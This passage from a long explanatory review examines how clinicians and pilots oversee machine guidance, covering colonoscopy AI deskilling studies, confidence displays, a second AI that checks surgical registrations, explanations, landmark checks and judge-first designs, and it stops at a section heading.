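| Frustration (0–20) | 6.4 | 15.0 |
| Time to respond to a tone | 1,039 ms | 1,151 ms |
| Match between estimated and real distances (correlation) | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| Questions about the patient's anatomy answered correctly (of 3) | 1.64 | 1.0 |

Participants judged the drill's distance from the dangerous structures equally well with and without the system. But when they used it, they knew less about the individual patient's anatomy, including the position of the vein, which the researchers had moved from its usual place. A surgeon who doesn't know where the vein runs is less likely to notice that the safe zone wrongly includes it. The evidence is weak, however, because anatomy was the only one of four measures of awareness to show a difference, and that difference was significant only on a one-sided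 test.

In a second experiment, the group tested whether people who learn with the system can operate without it. Twenty-one advanced medical students performed the operation unaided, practised it five times, and then performed it unaided again. Ten practised by hand and 11 with the system. After each practice operation, they compared their work with a model result.

Both groups improved. The students injured three structures in the first test and none in the last. They worked faster, found the operation less demanding and answered more questions about the patient's anatomy correctly (2.0 out of 3, up from 1.1). Their estimates of the remaining time were off by about 2 minutes, down from 11. None of these gains depended significantly on how they had practised. The researchers suggest that the system may have prevented mistakes while students learned to find their way.

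This is encouraging but far from conclusive, because if 11 people operate once each without an injury, the true injury rate could still be as high as 24%. The researchers argue that the differences between the groups were too small to matter, but in their own quality ratings, averaged over the two tests, the students who practised by hand did clearly better. Some of that advantage may have existed before the practice began. The two groups' ratings also changed by different amounts, a moderately large effect that could be chance (p ≈ 0.10).

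After five practice operations, neither group of students had measurably improved at judging how far the drill was from the structures they had to avoid, the skill that matters most for checking a crosshair. The experiment can't show whether the system interferes with learning that skill, because even the students who practised by hand didn't measurably learn it.

The students could also see the bone directly and compare it with the display. The researchers warn that trainees in keyhole surgery, where finding the way is harder, may be more tempted to follow the machine and neglect their own sense of direction.

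*The Effects of Artificial Intelligence Assistants* (Nelson, Kas and colleagues, 2025) tested a task closer to keyhole surgery, although with a mouse and keyboard. The 24 participants, aged 18 to 25, steered a virtual camera on the end of a rod until a circle inside a box came into view. As with a real laparoscope (the camera used in keyhole surgery on the abdomen), the camera pointed off at an angle, and rotating it changed which way the picture moved.

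Eight people trained without help. Eight had an overview of the workspace, which showed where the rod was and what the camera could see. The other eight had step-by-step directions, which showed where to move the mouse and which key to press. The researchers deliberately made both kinds of help slightly inaccurate. After four weekly training sessions, everyone did a fifth session without help.

In that last session, people who had trained with the overview moved the camera along a path 1.57 times as long as the ideal one, compared with 2.75 times for those who had trained with directions. This difference was statistically significant. People who had trained without help also did better than the directions group on every measure, but those differences could be due to chance.

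Nelson and colleagues conclude that people did not come to rely significantly on the help. But with eight people in each group, the experiment was likely to detect only very large differences, of about one and a half standard deviations. The results are consistent with the idea that trainees learn from seeing where the instrument is but not from being told how to move it. If so, a plain crosshair may harm learning less than a display that steers the surgeon along a planned path. The researchers plan a larger study that could test this.

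Some trainees may even benefit from machine guidance. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, reviewed the records of six doctors who had learned colonoscopy with or without software that marks polyps, which are growths on the bowel wall. Those who trained with the software had better quality measures in their later, independent work. But with only six doctors, one or two talented ones could account for the difference.

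### Experts after months of AI help

The best-known evidence that experts get worse also comes from colonoscopy. The software provides a simple form of spatial guidance by drawing a box around a suspected polyp on the live video. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a type of polyp that can turn into cancer.

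Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software for colonoscopy at the end of 2021. After that, the software was on or off depending on the date. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged nearly 28 years' experience.

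The doctors' adenoma detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 patients) to 22.4% (145 of 648). This drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) is unlikely to be due to chance. Adjusted for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower.

It is less clear whether the AI caused the drop, because the study did not randomly assign doctors to get used to AI and had no comparison group of centres that never introduced it. The later patients were also slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, and more of them were men, which would raise it. The analysis adjusted for age and sex, but the reason for the examination was unknown for 37% of patients.

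The workload changed even more, rising from 795 colonoscopies in the first period to 1,382 in the second, counting those done with and without AI. Poland had suspended its screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), pointed out that this increase, rather than the AI, could explain the drop. Busy doctors may withdraw the endoscope faster and see less, but the researchers had no data on withdrawal times.

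The results from the days when the AI was on lend this objection some support. The detection rate on those days was 25.3%, higher than on the AI-free days but lower than before the AI arrived. In 20 randomised trials that Budzyń and colleagues cite, AI raised the rate by an average of 8.1 percentage points. If it had helped that much in Poland and nothing else had changed, the rate should have been about 36%. Something seems to have lowered detection on both kinds of day, though the software may also have been less useful in these centres than in the trials. The cause could have been a heavier workload, different patients, or doctors who had begun to search less carefully whether or not the AI was on.

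Another possible explanation is regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high figures to fall back towards the average. The centre with the highest initial rate (39.7%) had the largest drop (about 12 percentage points). But rates also fell at the other three centres, so this is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

The number of advanced adenomas, the ones most likely to become cancer, hardly changed, from 0.062 per examination before to 0.063 after. If doctors were missing more growths, the additional ones were probably mostly less dangerous.

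Even if the AI was responsible, the doctors may not have lost any skill. To answer the objection that performance simply changes over time, Budzyń and colleagues argue that the skills of such experienced doctors would be unlikely to change much in so short a period. That is a fair point, but it also counts against the word "deskilling" in their title. Three months seems too short for someone with decades of practice to forget what a polyp looks like, but it is long enough to get out of the habit of searching every fold of the bowel. The researchers suggest that doctors became less motivated and less focused, and they cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy when AI was helping. If they are right, the Polish doctors were looking less, as people did in the flight simulator experiments.

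Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) interpret the change more favourably in their letter *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, calling it "skill reallocation". They argue that when a tool reliably takes over part of a job, people practise that part less and put their effort into the rest, such as exposing the whole bowel wall. They consider this harmless as long as hospitals preserve the skills that people need when the AI is missing or misleading. The general point is sensible, but the Polish figures show little benefit from the reallocated effort, since detection with the AI on was no better than before it was introduced. In their reply to the letters, Budzyń and colleagues pointed to similar losses of manual skill among pilots, but described their own work as hypothesis-generating and said that trials were still needed to determine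 whether the effect was real.

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo, Ide and colleagues, 2025), a longer study at one hospital in Japan, found no decline. From 2021 to 2023, the hospital had detection software in half of its examination rooms. The study compared 2,356 patients examined with AI to 2,356 similar patients examined without it. Doctors who had detected adenomas in at least 25% of patients before the software arrived kept their higher rate when working without it. Those who started below 25% showed no significant change.

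This is reassuring about three years of use, but the study was also observational, came from a single hospital, and matched patients imperfectly. *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), the researchers' response to critics, reports 31 invasive cancers in the patients examined without AI and 16 in those examined with it. The cancers averaged about 2 cm across, so doctors would hardly have needed software to see them, which suggests that the two groups probably differed from the start. The researchers add that studies of deskilling have varied too much in methods and populations to support a firm conclusion.

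Both groups of doctors alternated between working with and without the software, the Japanese by room and the Polish by date. Alternating gave the Japanese doctors regular practice at searching unaided, which could have protected their skills, but it can't by itself explain why only one group declined.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, the review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one. Nobody seems to have measured how well experienced surgeons locate an instrument without the navigation screen before and after years of using it, so their belief that navigation hasn't weakened their own skills remains untested.

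## Confidence displays, explanations and a second machine opinion

Surgeons can't check the navigation before every movement, so it would help them to know when it is most likely to be wrong. Some programs show the overseer an estimate of their own uncertainty, and researchers have built a second AI to assess the first system's output. The benefit of either method depends on how closely the extra information tracks real errors and on what the overseer does with it.

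### Pilots and ice

Ice can cause an aircraft's wings or tail to stall, and the recoveries are nearly opposite. A pilot generally pushes the nose down for a wing stall and pulls back for a tail stall, so an aid that identifies the wrong kind of icing can do serious harm.

*Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty* describes an experiment in which 27 pilots each flew 20 simulated approaches with icing. Nine had no aid, nine had a status display that showed the problem, and nine had a command display that gave instructions. Both displays helped when they were right, but pilots using them did worse than those with no aid when the displays were wrong, especially with the command display.

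McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested a confidence display with 30 instructor pilots. Each pilot flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator, using a neural-network decision aid for icing. The researchers told 15 pilots only how reliable the aid was overall, and gave the other 15 a continually updated display of its confidence.

Pilots who saw the updated confidence had significantly fewer icing-related stalls and estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. They were also more likely to reverse their first response to the ice when it didn't work.

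This study is probably the best evidence for confidence displays, because the participants were professionals and the researchers counted stalls instead of asking for opinions. But some of the benefit may have come from pilots correcting their mistakes after the aircraft responded badly, which would be too late for a surgeon who has already drilled.

### What people do with a low-confidence warning

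Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) note in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* that a common strategy among pilots in the icing experiment was to reject all low-confidence advice, even though some of it was right.

That strategy would work badly in surgery. If a display flagged exactly the riskiest tenth of operations in the earlier example, which contain nine tenths of the errors, about 98% of the flagged registrations would still be good. A surgeon who rejected every flagged registration would discard about 55 good ones for every bad one. The flag is a reason to touch a landmark or take an X-ray, a much smaller step than rejecting the guidance.

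Tatasciore and colleagues asked 131 students to choose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 200 missions. An aid recommended one of the two and was right 75% of the time. About half the students also saw a label with each recommendation, showing whether the aid was "somewhat" or "highly" confident. When the aid was less confident, these students rejected more of the wrong advice but also more of the right advice. Overall, they did no better than students without the labels.

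In signal detection terms, the label moved the students' cut-off but didn't measurably improve their sensitivity (d′). A stricter cut-off makes sense when an aid is more likely to be wrong, so a label that tracked errors closely should help at least a little. Two levels of confidence may have been too crude for that.

People can also disregard a confidence display. In *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, participants used a simulated drone to inspect roads for potholes. In bad weather, the automatic inspection became less reliable than the participants' own, and a reliability indicator showed a large drop. Participants who received no further prompt still kept relying on the automatic inspection. Groups who were prompted when they relied on it too much were better at telling potholes from sound road in bad weather.

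Such a prompt requires software that can detect when it has become less reliable. The same was true of the letters "SOL" and "DR" on the *Royal Majesty*'s GPS receiver, which were in effect a confidence display that the officers overlooked. A navigation system cannot detect that its reference marker has been knocked, because nothing in its data has changed.

When the software does have some sign that it may be wrong, a simple label can be useful. AuntMinnieEurope's *Radiographer judgment still essential in AI-assisted x-ray* reports a study by Brurberg and colleagues of software that reads X-rays. The software had labelled 57% of its false positives "doubtful". Leaving those out raised its specificity from 90% to 96%. Its sensitivity could not change, because sensitivity depends only on patients who have something wrong. A hospital would also need to know how many real findings the software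 labelled doubtful, since ignoring every doubtful result would miss those findings too.

### How software estimates registration uncertainty

Surgeons who see a mismatch between a scan and the brain may be unable to tell whether the registration is wrong or removing part of a tumour has moved the tissue. Luo, Frisken and colleagues (2019), in *Are Registration Uncertainty and Error Monotonically Associated?*, suggest that a map of the expected error would help surgeons decide. That map is hard to draw because the true positions are unknown.

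Their method starts by finding features that appear both in an earlier ultrasound scan and in one taken during the operation. Each matched pair shows how far the tissue has moved at that point. For the points in between, the software assumes that nearby tissue moves in a similar way, with a similarity that fades with distance x:

$$k(x) = e^{-x^2/a}$$

The constant a sets how quickly it fades. From this assumption, the software calculates both a best estimate of the movement at each point and a variance, which measures how uncertain the estimate is:

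$$\Sigma_* = K_{**} - K_*^{T} K^{-1} K_*$$

K holds the similarities among the matched features, K* those between the features and the new points, and K** those among the new points. With only one matched feature, the variance at distance x from it, as a share of the maximum, is

$$1 - e^{-2x^2/a}$$

If a is 200 mm², the uncertainty (the square root of the variance) is 47% of its maximum at 5 mm from the feature and 99% at 20 mm. The software colours each point by its uncertainty and lays the colours over the scan. In one illustration by Luo and colleagues, red marks areas of low uncertainty, so a surgeon used to red as a warning could easily mistake them for areas of high uncertainty.

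The variance formula uses the positions of the matched features but not how far the tissue moved. If the software mismatches a feature, the estimate around it will be wrong, but the map will still show low uncertainty there. The map therefore shows where the software had data more than where it made mistakes.

### Whether stated uncertainty tracks real error

Luo and colleagues tested the map on 23 sets of ultrasound scans from patients with brain tumours, with landmarks the software had not used to estimate the movement. For each patient, they ranked the landmarks by stated uncertainty and by actual error, then measured how well the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 would mean none.

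The average correlation between stated uncertainty and error was 0.29 for landmarks marked by hand and 0.40 for landmarks found by software. If uncertainty and error follow a roughly normal pattern, the landmark with the higher stated uncertainty in any pair would have the larger error about 60% of the time in the first set and 64% in the second, compared with 50% for guessing.

The relationship is weak partly because a point far from every matched feature gets high uncertainty even if the tissue there has barely moved. The researchers concluded that the method might not be feasible in practice.

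They also compared uncertainty and error over small blocks of the image, which are closer to what a surgeon would look at, and found consistently low correlations. This result is harder to interpret because they had no dense landmarks within the blocks. They instead measured error by how different the blocks looked, and removing a tumour changes how tissue looks even when the alignment is perfect.

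That study tested one method in one kind of operation, and researchers have since tried others. In their 2026 review, Cho and colleagues cite their own group's work on how uncertainty relates to accuracy in 2D/3D registration, and describe the measures only as potential confidence indicators. They also cite Geshvadi and colleagues (2025), who developed ways to show how confidence varies across the surgical field during a virtual tumour operation. *Uncertainty Estimation for Pretrained Medical Image Registration Models* (2025) presents a method that estimates uncertainty while a registration network runs, so engineers can apply it to networks they have already trained.

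*Reliability-Aware CT-MRI Registration* (2026) turns several such signs into a traffic-light rating of accept, review or repeat. Its score combines how much the registration improved the match, how well the anatomy overlaps, and two tests that don't require the true position. One repeats the calculation to see whether the answer is stable. The other registers the images in both directions and checks whether each point returns to where it started. The evaluation covered brain, abdomen or neck scans from 18 patients.

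These tests should catch registration errors that vary from run to run, but they are less likely to catch errors that are consistent. Software that aligns a vertebra with its neighbour could do so on every run and in both directions, so every point would return to where it started. Eighteen patients are also far too few to show how well the traffic light would work for errors that occur once in 500 operations.

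The machine can also use its uncertainty estimates itself. *Landmark Detection Uncertainty as a Reliability Weight* describes software for registering pelvic X-rays. The software estimates how reliably it has located each landmark, then gives the doubtful ones less weight or drops the worst. Where this works, it seems a better use of the information because it requires nothing of a busy surgeon.

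### A second AI that accepts or rejects

The Johns Hopkins group has also trained a separate AI to check registrations. Cho and colleagues (2025) used five pelvic specimens and 200 real or simulated X-rays of each. They ran registration software 100 times on every X-ray from varied starting positions, which produced results both within and beyond their 2 mm limit for an acceptable registration.

The checker takes the real X-ray and a simulated one based on the registration. It extracts features from both, relates each image's features to the other's, and accepts or rejects the registration. The researchers trained it on four specimens and tested it on the fifth, repeating this until they had tested it on all five. It was right 76% of the time.

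To explain a verdict, the program draws a heat map using a method called Grad-CAM. The last image-processing layer of the network contains many small maps, A, each of which responds to some pattern in the pictures. The method calculates how strongly each map influences the verdict, uses the result as a weight, w, and adds the maps together, keeping only what favours the verdict:

$$H = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k w_k A_k\Big)$$

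Bright areas on the heat map show which parts of the X-ray pushed the checker towards its verdict. They don't necessarily show where the bones don't line up, and the checker also produces a heat map when its verdict is wrong.

The program also displays a prediction set, which contains "accept", "reject" or both. To build it, the researchers took registrations with known answers and scored how badly each true answer fitted the checker's output. They then set a threshold so that 90% of those scores were at or below it. For a new registration, the set includes every label whose score is within the threshold. A single label indicates fairly high confidence, and both labels together indicate uncertainty.

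The 90%, which is easy to misread, means that the set contains the right label in about 90% of all cases, provided that new cases resemble the old ones. Sets with both labels always contain the right one, so the errors fall among sets with one label. If 40 sets in 100 contain both labels and ten sets are wrong, then ten of the 60 confident, single-label verdicts are wrong, or 17%.

### What happened when people used it

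Five people with engineering backgrounds judged 12 registrations in each of three conditions: without the checker, with its verdict, and with its verdict plus the explanations. The researchers chose equal numbers of cases that the checker had rightly accepted, rightly rejected, wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected. They weighted the results by how often each kind of case occurred in the full test set.

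| Who or what judged | Weighted accuracy |
|---|---|
| People alone | 55% |
| People with the checker's verdict | 71% |
| People with the verdict and explanations | 68% |
| Checker alone | 76% |
| A rule that rejects everything | 72% |

The last row is derived from the study's figures and does not appear in the study. About 72% of the registrations in the test set were bad, so someone who rejected every one without looking would have been more accurate than the people who had help. Accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how useful any of these arrangements would be.

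The three-point gap between verdicts with and without explanations is too small to show by itself that explanations made a difference. Five people each judged three cases of each kind, so each weighted figure rests on 15 judgements per kind. One changed answer on a registration that the checker had rightly rejected would move the weighted figure by 3.6 points.

People usually did well when the checker was right but struggled to override it when it was wrong. Explanations helped modestly with some of the checker's errors, but people still did not consistently do better on those cases than they did unaided. Participants nevertheless trusted the checker more when it came with explanations.

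A revised version of the paper reports that collaboration improved sensitivity, precision and specificity. This is consistent with the first version if the gains are over people working alone, who did much worse than people with help. But an overseer who copied all the checker's verdicts would also have beaten people working alone, by 76% to 55%, without catching any of its errors. To tell whether people did more than copy the checker, we would need to know how often they rejected bad registrations that it had passed.

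### The same problem one level up

A second AI is supposed to help a surgeon decide when to believe the first, but the surgeon must then decide when to believe the second. The numerical case for deferring is even stronger than before, because the checker was right about 3.2 times as often as it was wrong. People could improve on its accuracy only if they were more than 3.2 times as likely to override a wrong verdict as a right one.

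The required ratio rises as the machine gets more accurate. In the study that AuntMinnieEurope reports, the X-ray software was right in 965 cases and wrong in 85, so radiographers had to override its wrong assessments at more than 11 times the rate of its right ones to correct more errors than they introduced. They overrode 33% of the wrong assessments and 18% of the right ones, a ratio of less than two. If every override reversed the software's verdict, they corrected 28 errors and introduced 176.

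Overrides can still be worthwhile if they catch the more harmful errors. In surgery, a wrongly accepted registration can do far more harm than a wrongly rejected one. A sensible rule would let either the surgeon or the checker pause the operation to recheck the registration, and would require new evidence before the surgeon could dismiss the checker's rejection.

Under such a rule, a second machine can reduce the number of missed errors even if people rely on it. The test-set figures imply that the checker wrongly passed about 26% of the bad registrations. Suppose a surgeon alone would miss 30%. If the two fail independently, the pair misses only 7.8%. If the checker's "accept" reassures the surgeon so much that they miss 80% of the errors it passed, the pair misses 21%, which is still better than either alone but loses most of the potential benefit.

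### The independence that two machines need

The same reasoning applies to two machines with different ways of failing. The chance that both miss an error is the product of their separate miss rates only if

$$P(A \text{ and } B \text{ miss} \mid \text{bad}) = P(A \text{ misses} \mid \text{bad}) \times P(B \text{ misses} \mid \text{bad})$$

The second checker should be independent of the first, just as a surgeon's judgement should be independent of the screen. If a registration is bad, the second checker should be equally likely to pass it whether or not the first did.

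Two programs can fail this test without exchanging any information, because some errors are harder to catch than others. Suppose half of all bad registrations are wrong in depth and half are wrong sideways, and that each of two checkers misses 50% of the depth errors and 2% of the sideways errors. Each misses 26% overall. If their misses were independent, both would miss 6.8% of errors, but these two both miss 12.5%, almost all of them in depth.

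The Johns Hopkins checker works from the same X-ray and CT scan as the registration software. It may well have learned to use signs that the software's similarity measure ignores, but it can't recover depth information that the X-ray doesn't contain. Giving it a second X-ray from the side would probably add more than giving the first X-ray to a third program. A program from a different company could also miss the same errors if it was trained on similar pictures.

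False alarms also limit the benefit. The test-set figures imply that the checker rejected about 18% of acceptable registrations, which gives a d′ of about 1.5. That is a little better than people judging outlines on X-rays, but worse than a surgeon with navigation and a probe. If one registration in 500 were bad, a checker with those rates would raise about 124 false alarms for every error it caught. The share of good registrations that the tested checker accepted also varied widely between specimens, so it could raise many more false alarms for some patients.

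In their review, Cho and colleagues describe an earlier automatic check of 2D/3D registration that failed in more than 6% of cases, even within the application it was designed for. They conclude that purely algorithmic checking is inadequate for so critical a task. The figures support that conclusion for checkers that decide alone, but they don't rule out using a checker as one alarm among several if its makers can reduce its false alarms.

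### Whether explanations help experts catch errors

An explanation can make people more likely to accept good advice, more likely to reject bad advice, or both. Only rejecting more bad advice raises the catch rate, and there is little evidence that explanations have this effect.

Tatasciore and colleagues found that showing more of the aid's reasoning made their students faster and more accurate and lowered their perceived workload. The fuller display showed which conditions the aid had taken into account and their predicted effect on each vehicle. But in two earlier experiments by members of the same group, participants improved mostly by accepting more right advice, and they also became more inclined to agree with the aid. The group also cites an experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues in which a fuller display made people worse at telling right advice from wrong.

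Experts may get less from explanations than nonexperts. AuntMinnie's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts* describes an experiment in which 106 radiologists and 117 doctors from internal and emergency medicine each read eight chest X-rays with diagnostic advice. Marks on the image showing what the advice referred to made the other doctors more accurate but had no significant effect on the radiologists. Since the advice was correct, the experiment can't show whether the marks would have helped anyone reject a wrong diagnosis.

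An explanation for a wrong answer can do harm. When clinicians were choosing antidepressants, explanations attached to incorrect predictions made their choices worse. Nagendran and colleagues found no correlation between how useful clinicians said an explanation was and how much it influenced them, so a hospital cannot find out which explanations work by asking the people who use them. In *Evidence-based XAI*, Famiglini, Campagner and colleagues (2024) compared heat maps in AI-assisted diagnosis and found that the style of the map affected how accurate people were.

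No published experiment seems to have tested whether explanations help practising surgeons reject a wrong registration. According to the 2026 review by Cho and colleagues, explainable AI for surgery consists largely of concepts that current robotic systems have not adopted. The review also cites a finding that lack of transparency is the main barrier to using AI in spinal and cranial surgery. Manufacturers therefore have a commercial reason to add explanations, whether or not these help anyone catch errors.

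Explanations are most likely to help when they direct the overseer to evidence that is easier to check than the original question. Tatasciore's students could compare the aid's reasoning with conditions shown on their own map. A heat map doesn't give a surgeon anything similar to check, since knowing that the checker relied on the left side of the pelvis doesn't show whether the bones there line up. The circles in the group's 2023 experiment were closer to what an overseer needs because they showed people where to look and let them judge what they saw, although accuracy remained modest.

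## Required checks, training on failures and tests with planted errors

A heat map gives surgeons nothing to verify, but they can check a crosshair by touching a bony edge with a tracked probe and looking at the screen. This takes a few seconds and shows whether the crosshair is right at that spot. Hospitals can require checks like this, train people on the machine's failures, and plant errors to find out how many of them people catch.

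### The landmark check

Condino and colleagues describe how surgeons check a navigation system with a probe. Done in full, the check has six steps.

1. The surgeon picks at least three landmarks near the target. They must not lie on one line, and the surgeon must be able to find each one exactly on both the patient and the scan.
2. The surgeon puts the probe's tip on one landmark and then looks at the screen.
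3. The surgeon estimates the gap between the crosshair and the same landmark on the scan. This gap is the TRE at that point.
4. The surgeon does the same at the other landmarks.
5. If any gap is too large, the team registers again and starts over.
6. The surgeon repeats the whole check during the operation, because the registration can get worse.

The reason for using three landmarks is rotation. If the picture has rotated about the line through two landmarks, both will still look right. A target at distance r from that line will be off by

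$$2r\sin(\theta/2)$$

where θ is the angle of rotation. With a rotation of 3 degrees, a target 40 mm from the line is off by 2.1 mm. A third landmark 40 mm from the line would show the same gap, but one only 10 mm away would show 0.5 mm, which a surgeon would probably miss. The landmarks therefore need to be well spread out.

The points used to check accuracy should be ones that the software did not use for the registration. The software has already fitted the image to the points it used, so the image may look more accurate there than elsewhere. The surgeons in *Intraoperative Computed Tomography, Ultrasound, and Augmented Reality*, a study of epilepsy surgery, could check accuracy on artificial landmarks they had left out of the registration.

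Smooth bone is a poor landmark because the crosshair still appears on the surface wherever the surgeon touches it, even if the picture has slid along the bone. For the spine, *Quantification of computational geometric congruence in surface-based registration* recommends touching the facet joints, where a vertebra meets its neighbours, with a sharp-tipped tool. The surgeon then slides the tool in two directions along the plates of bone at the back of the vertebra, and along the tip of the spinous process. Sliding probably helps because the mismatch shows up when the tool reaches an edge.

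Surgeons also need to know how large a gap is too large. *Electromagnetic navigation-guided TOES for parapharyngeal tumors*, a study of operations beside the throat, describes a protocol in which the team repeats the registration until the system reports an error below 2.5 mm, then must complete a two-stage accuracy check before removing any tumour. The paper calls the reported figure the TRE, but it probably reflects only the fit at the landmarks, so the separate check is even more important.

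*ReMIND*, a database of brain operations, describes a looser practice. The surgeons compared the probe with surface landmarks by eye and repeated the registration if they saw a "substantial inaccuracy". Because this standard sets no numerical limit, a surgeon in a hurry can decide that a 3 mm error isn't substantial.

Even a careful landmark check reveals some errors and not others.

| Error | Does touching landmarks reveal it? |
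|---|---|
| The whole picture has shifted | Yes, at any sharp landmark |
| The picture has rotated | Yes, if the landmarks are well spread and not in one line |
| Someone has knocked the reference marker | Only if the surgeon checks after the knock |
| The software has stored the wrong shape for a tool | Only if the surgeon checks with that tool |
| The brain has sagged | Not on bone. Blood vessels show movement at the surface but not at depth |
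| The surgeon's push moves a vertebra | Not if the surgeon checks without pushing |
| The software has matched a vertebra to its neighbour | Often not, because each landmark has a near twin one level away |

The choice of tool for testing registration matters. The software drew the TruDi curette in the wrong position, but a surgeon who tested the registration with an ordinary pointer would have found nothing wrong. *The Impact of Navigation in Lumbar Spine Surgery* advises registering every instrument before using it.

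### How often surgeons check, and when

Condino and colleagues say that surgeons usually do the check only once, immediately after registration, and on a single target, because clear landmarks are hard to find and repeated checks can make the operation too long. They give no figures, and their description seems to conflict with the German survey, in which nearly all surgeons said they checked before a critical step and most said they checked repeatedly in long operations. Surgeons may overstate how often they check, or habits may differ between hospitals. Navigation systems track the probe throughout, so researchers could probably settle the question by counting checks in the recordings, but nobody seems to have published such a count.

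If Condino and colleagues are right, most surgeons check at the wrong time. Suppose half of all bad registrations are bad from the start, the other half go wrong between registration and drilling, and a check catches 90% of the errors present at the time. A single check straight after registration would then catch 45% of all the errors, while one just before drilling would catch 90%. A hospital that could enforce only one check should therefore choose the later one, although the early check is still useful because a registration that is bad from the start can also put the incision in the wrong place.

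More checking also means more false alarms. Suppose touching a landmark gives a false alarm 5% of the time, because the probe slips or the surgeon picks slightly the wrong spot. If the surgeon touches three landmarks at each of three checks, 37% of operations with a good registration would have at least one false alarm. Condino and colleagues consider false alarms less dangerous than missed errors, but warn that they can make surgeons distrust the guidance and repeat steps unnecessarily.

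A simple remedy is to touch a suspicious landmark again and re-register only if the gap is still there. If the two touches go wrong independently, only about 2% of good operations would then have a needless re-registration. The rule would also miss a few more real errors, since a landmark that reveals an error 90% of the time with one touch would reveal it on both touches only 81% of the time.

### An X-ray before the irreversible step

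*The Impact of Navigation in Lumbar Spine Surgery* describes using imaging during the operation to verify the implants' final positions. This can catch a misplaced screw before the operation ends, but by then the drill has gone through the bone, and replacing the screw doesn't repair a torn artery or a damaged nerve.

Before drilling, surgeons can place a thin wire or a probe at the planned entry point, take one X-ray from the front and another from the side, and compare both with the navigation display. The second view matters because a single X-ray does not show errors in depth. The X-rays can also reveal that the navigation system has been matched to the wrong vertebra, if someone counts the vertebrae from a reliable starting point such as the base of the spine.

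The pair of X-rays taken before the first hole is the most valuable, because it can reveal a guidance error before it affects any of the screws. Later X-rays are worth taking when the surgeon moves to vertebrae further from the reference marker or when someone may have knocked the marker.

X-rays are a limited check because an error of 1 or 2 mm is hard to see on them and soft tissue, such as a brain tumour, barely shows up. For brain surgery, *Intraoperative Computed Tomography, Ultrasound, and Augmented Reality* describes checking the navigation with ultrasound before removing tissue.

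### Judging before looking

The landmark check is also useful because the surgeon locates the landmark by sight and touch before looking at the screen. A surgeon who watches the screen while settling the probe may nudge the tip until the crosshair looks right, and the check is then no longer independent of the display. The surgeon can do the same for a hidden target by saying how deep they think the tip is before looking at the screen.

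The best-known experiment on this idea comes from outside medicine. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately, sometimes with a confidence figure. Others used one of three designs meant to make them think harder. They had to answer before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to get it.

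| Choosing the ingredient to remove | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Designs that force thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Right answer when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Right answer overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The designs undid slightly less than half of the harm from wrong advice. They also seem to have made people less accurate when the AI was right. Since overall accuracy hardly changed, the averages imply that accuracy in those cases fell from about 72% to 67%. That drop is small enough to be chance, but it would make sense if the designs made people warier of all advice.

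Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences among the three designs. Their experiment therefore can't show whether committing to an answer matters, or whether any delay that gives people time to think works just as well.

Participants rated the three designs as more complex than the ordinary displays, but liked and trusted them only slightly less. Across all the designs, people who liked and trusted the system more tended to do worse when it was wrong. A hospital that chooses the display its surgeons like best may therefore end up with the one on which they miss the most errors.

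*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent trial, in which 70 US physicians diagnosed up to six written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. One group of 27 saw the AI's opinion before giving their own. The other 43 answered first, then saw the AI's opinion and could revise their answers.

The doctors who saw the AI first scored 85%, and those who judged first scored 82%. The difference could easily be chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6 points). But the doctors who saw the AI first scored significantly higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, by 8.9 points. Those who judged first took an average of 688 seconds per case, compared with 631 for those who saw the AI first. That difference could also be chance, but it grew to 92 seconds and became significant when the researchers left out six doctors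 who had not followed the instructions.

We can learn little from these results about catching errors, because the researchers didn't plant any. The AI alone scored 87% and the doctors alone scored 75%, so following the AI usually helped. When a machine is that much better, a method that makes people follow it less could lower their average score even while helping them catch more of its errors. The AI did sometimes mislead the doctors who judged first. After they saw its opinion, their scores on the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

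Having doctors judge first in the trial also seems to have made the AI's answers less independent, because the doctors pasted their own answers into the AI along with the case. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the doctor had judged first and 3% of the time when the AI had gone first. Ordinary surgical navigation avoids this problem because an infrared tracker receives no information about the surgeon's opinion. A surgical assistant that takes spoken questions might not avoid it, unless its software finalizes the answer before the surgeon speaks.

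Committing first also doesn't stop people from giving in afterwards. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of judgements in pathology, people shifted towards the AI's figures whether or not the system was accurate, and shifted further under time pressure. The shift was larger than the 50% that an earlier study had suggested as rational. A surgeon who says "20 mm deep" and then sees 26 on the screen may decide that 26 looks right. But because the surgeon has already said 20, everyone in the room knows there is a disagreement. A hospital could require the surgeon to settle it with a landmark or an X-ray instead of changing their mind.

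### Training people on the machine's failures

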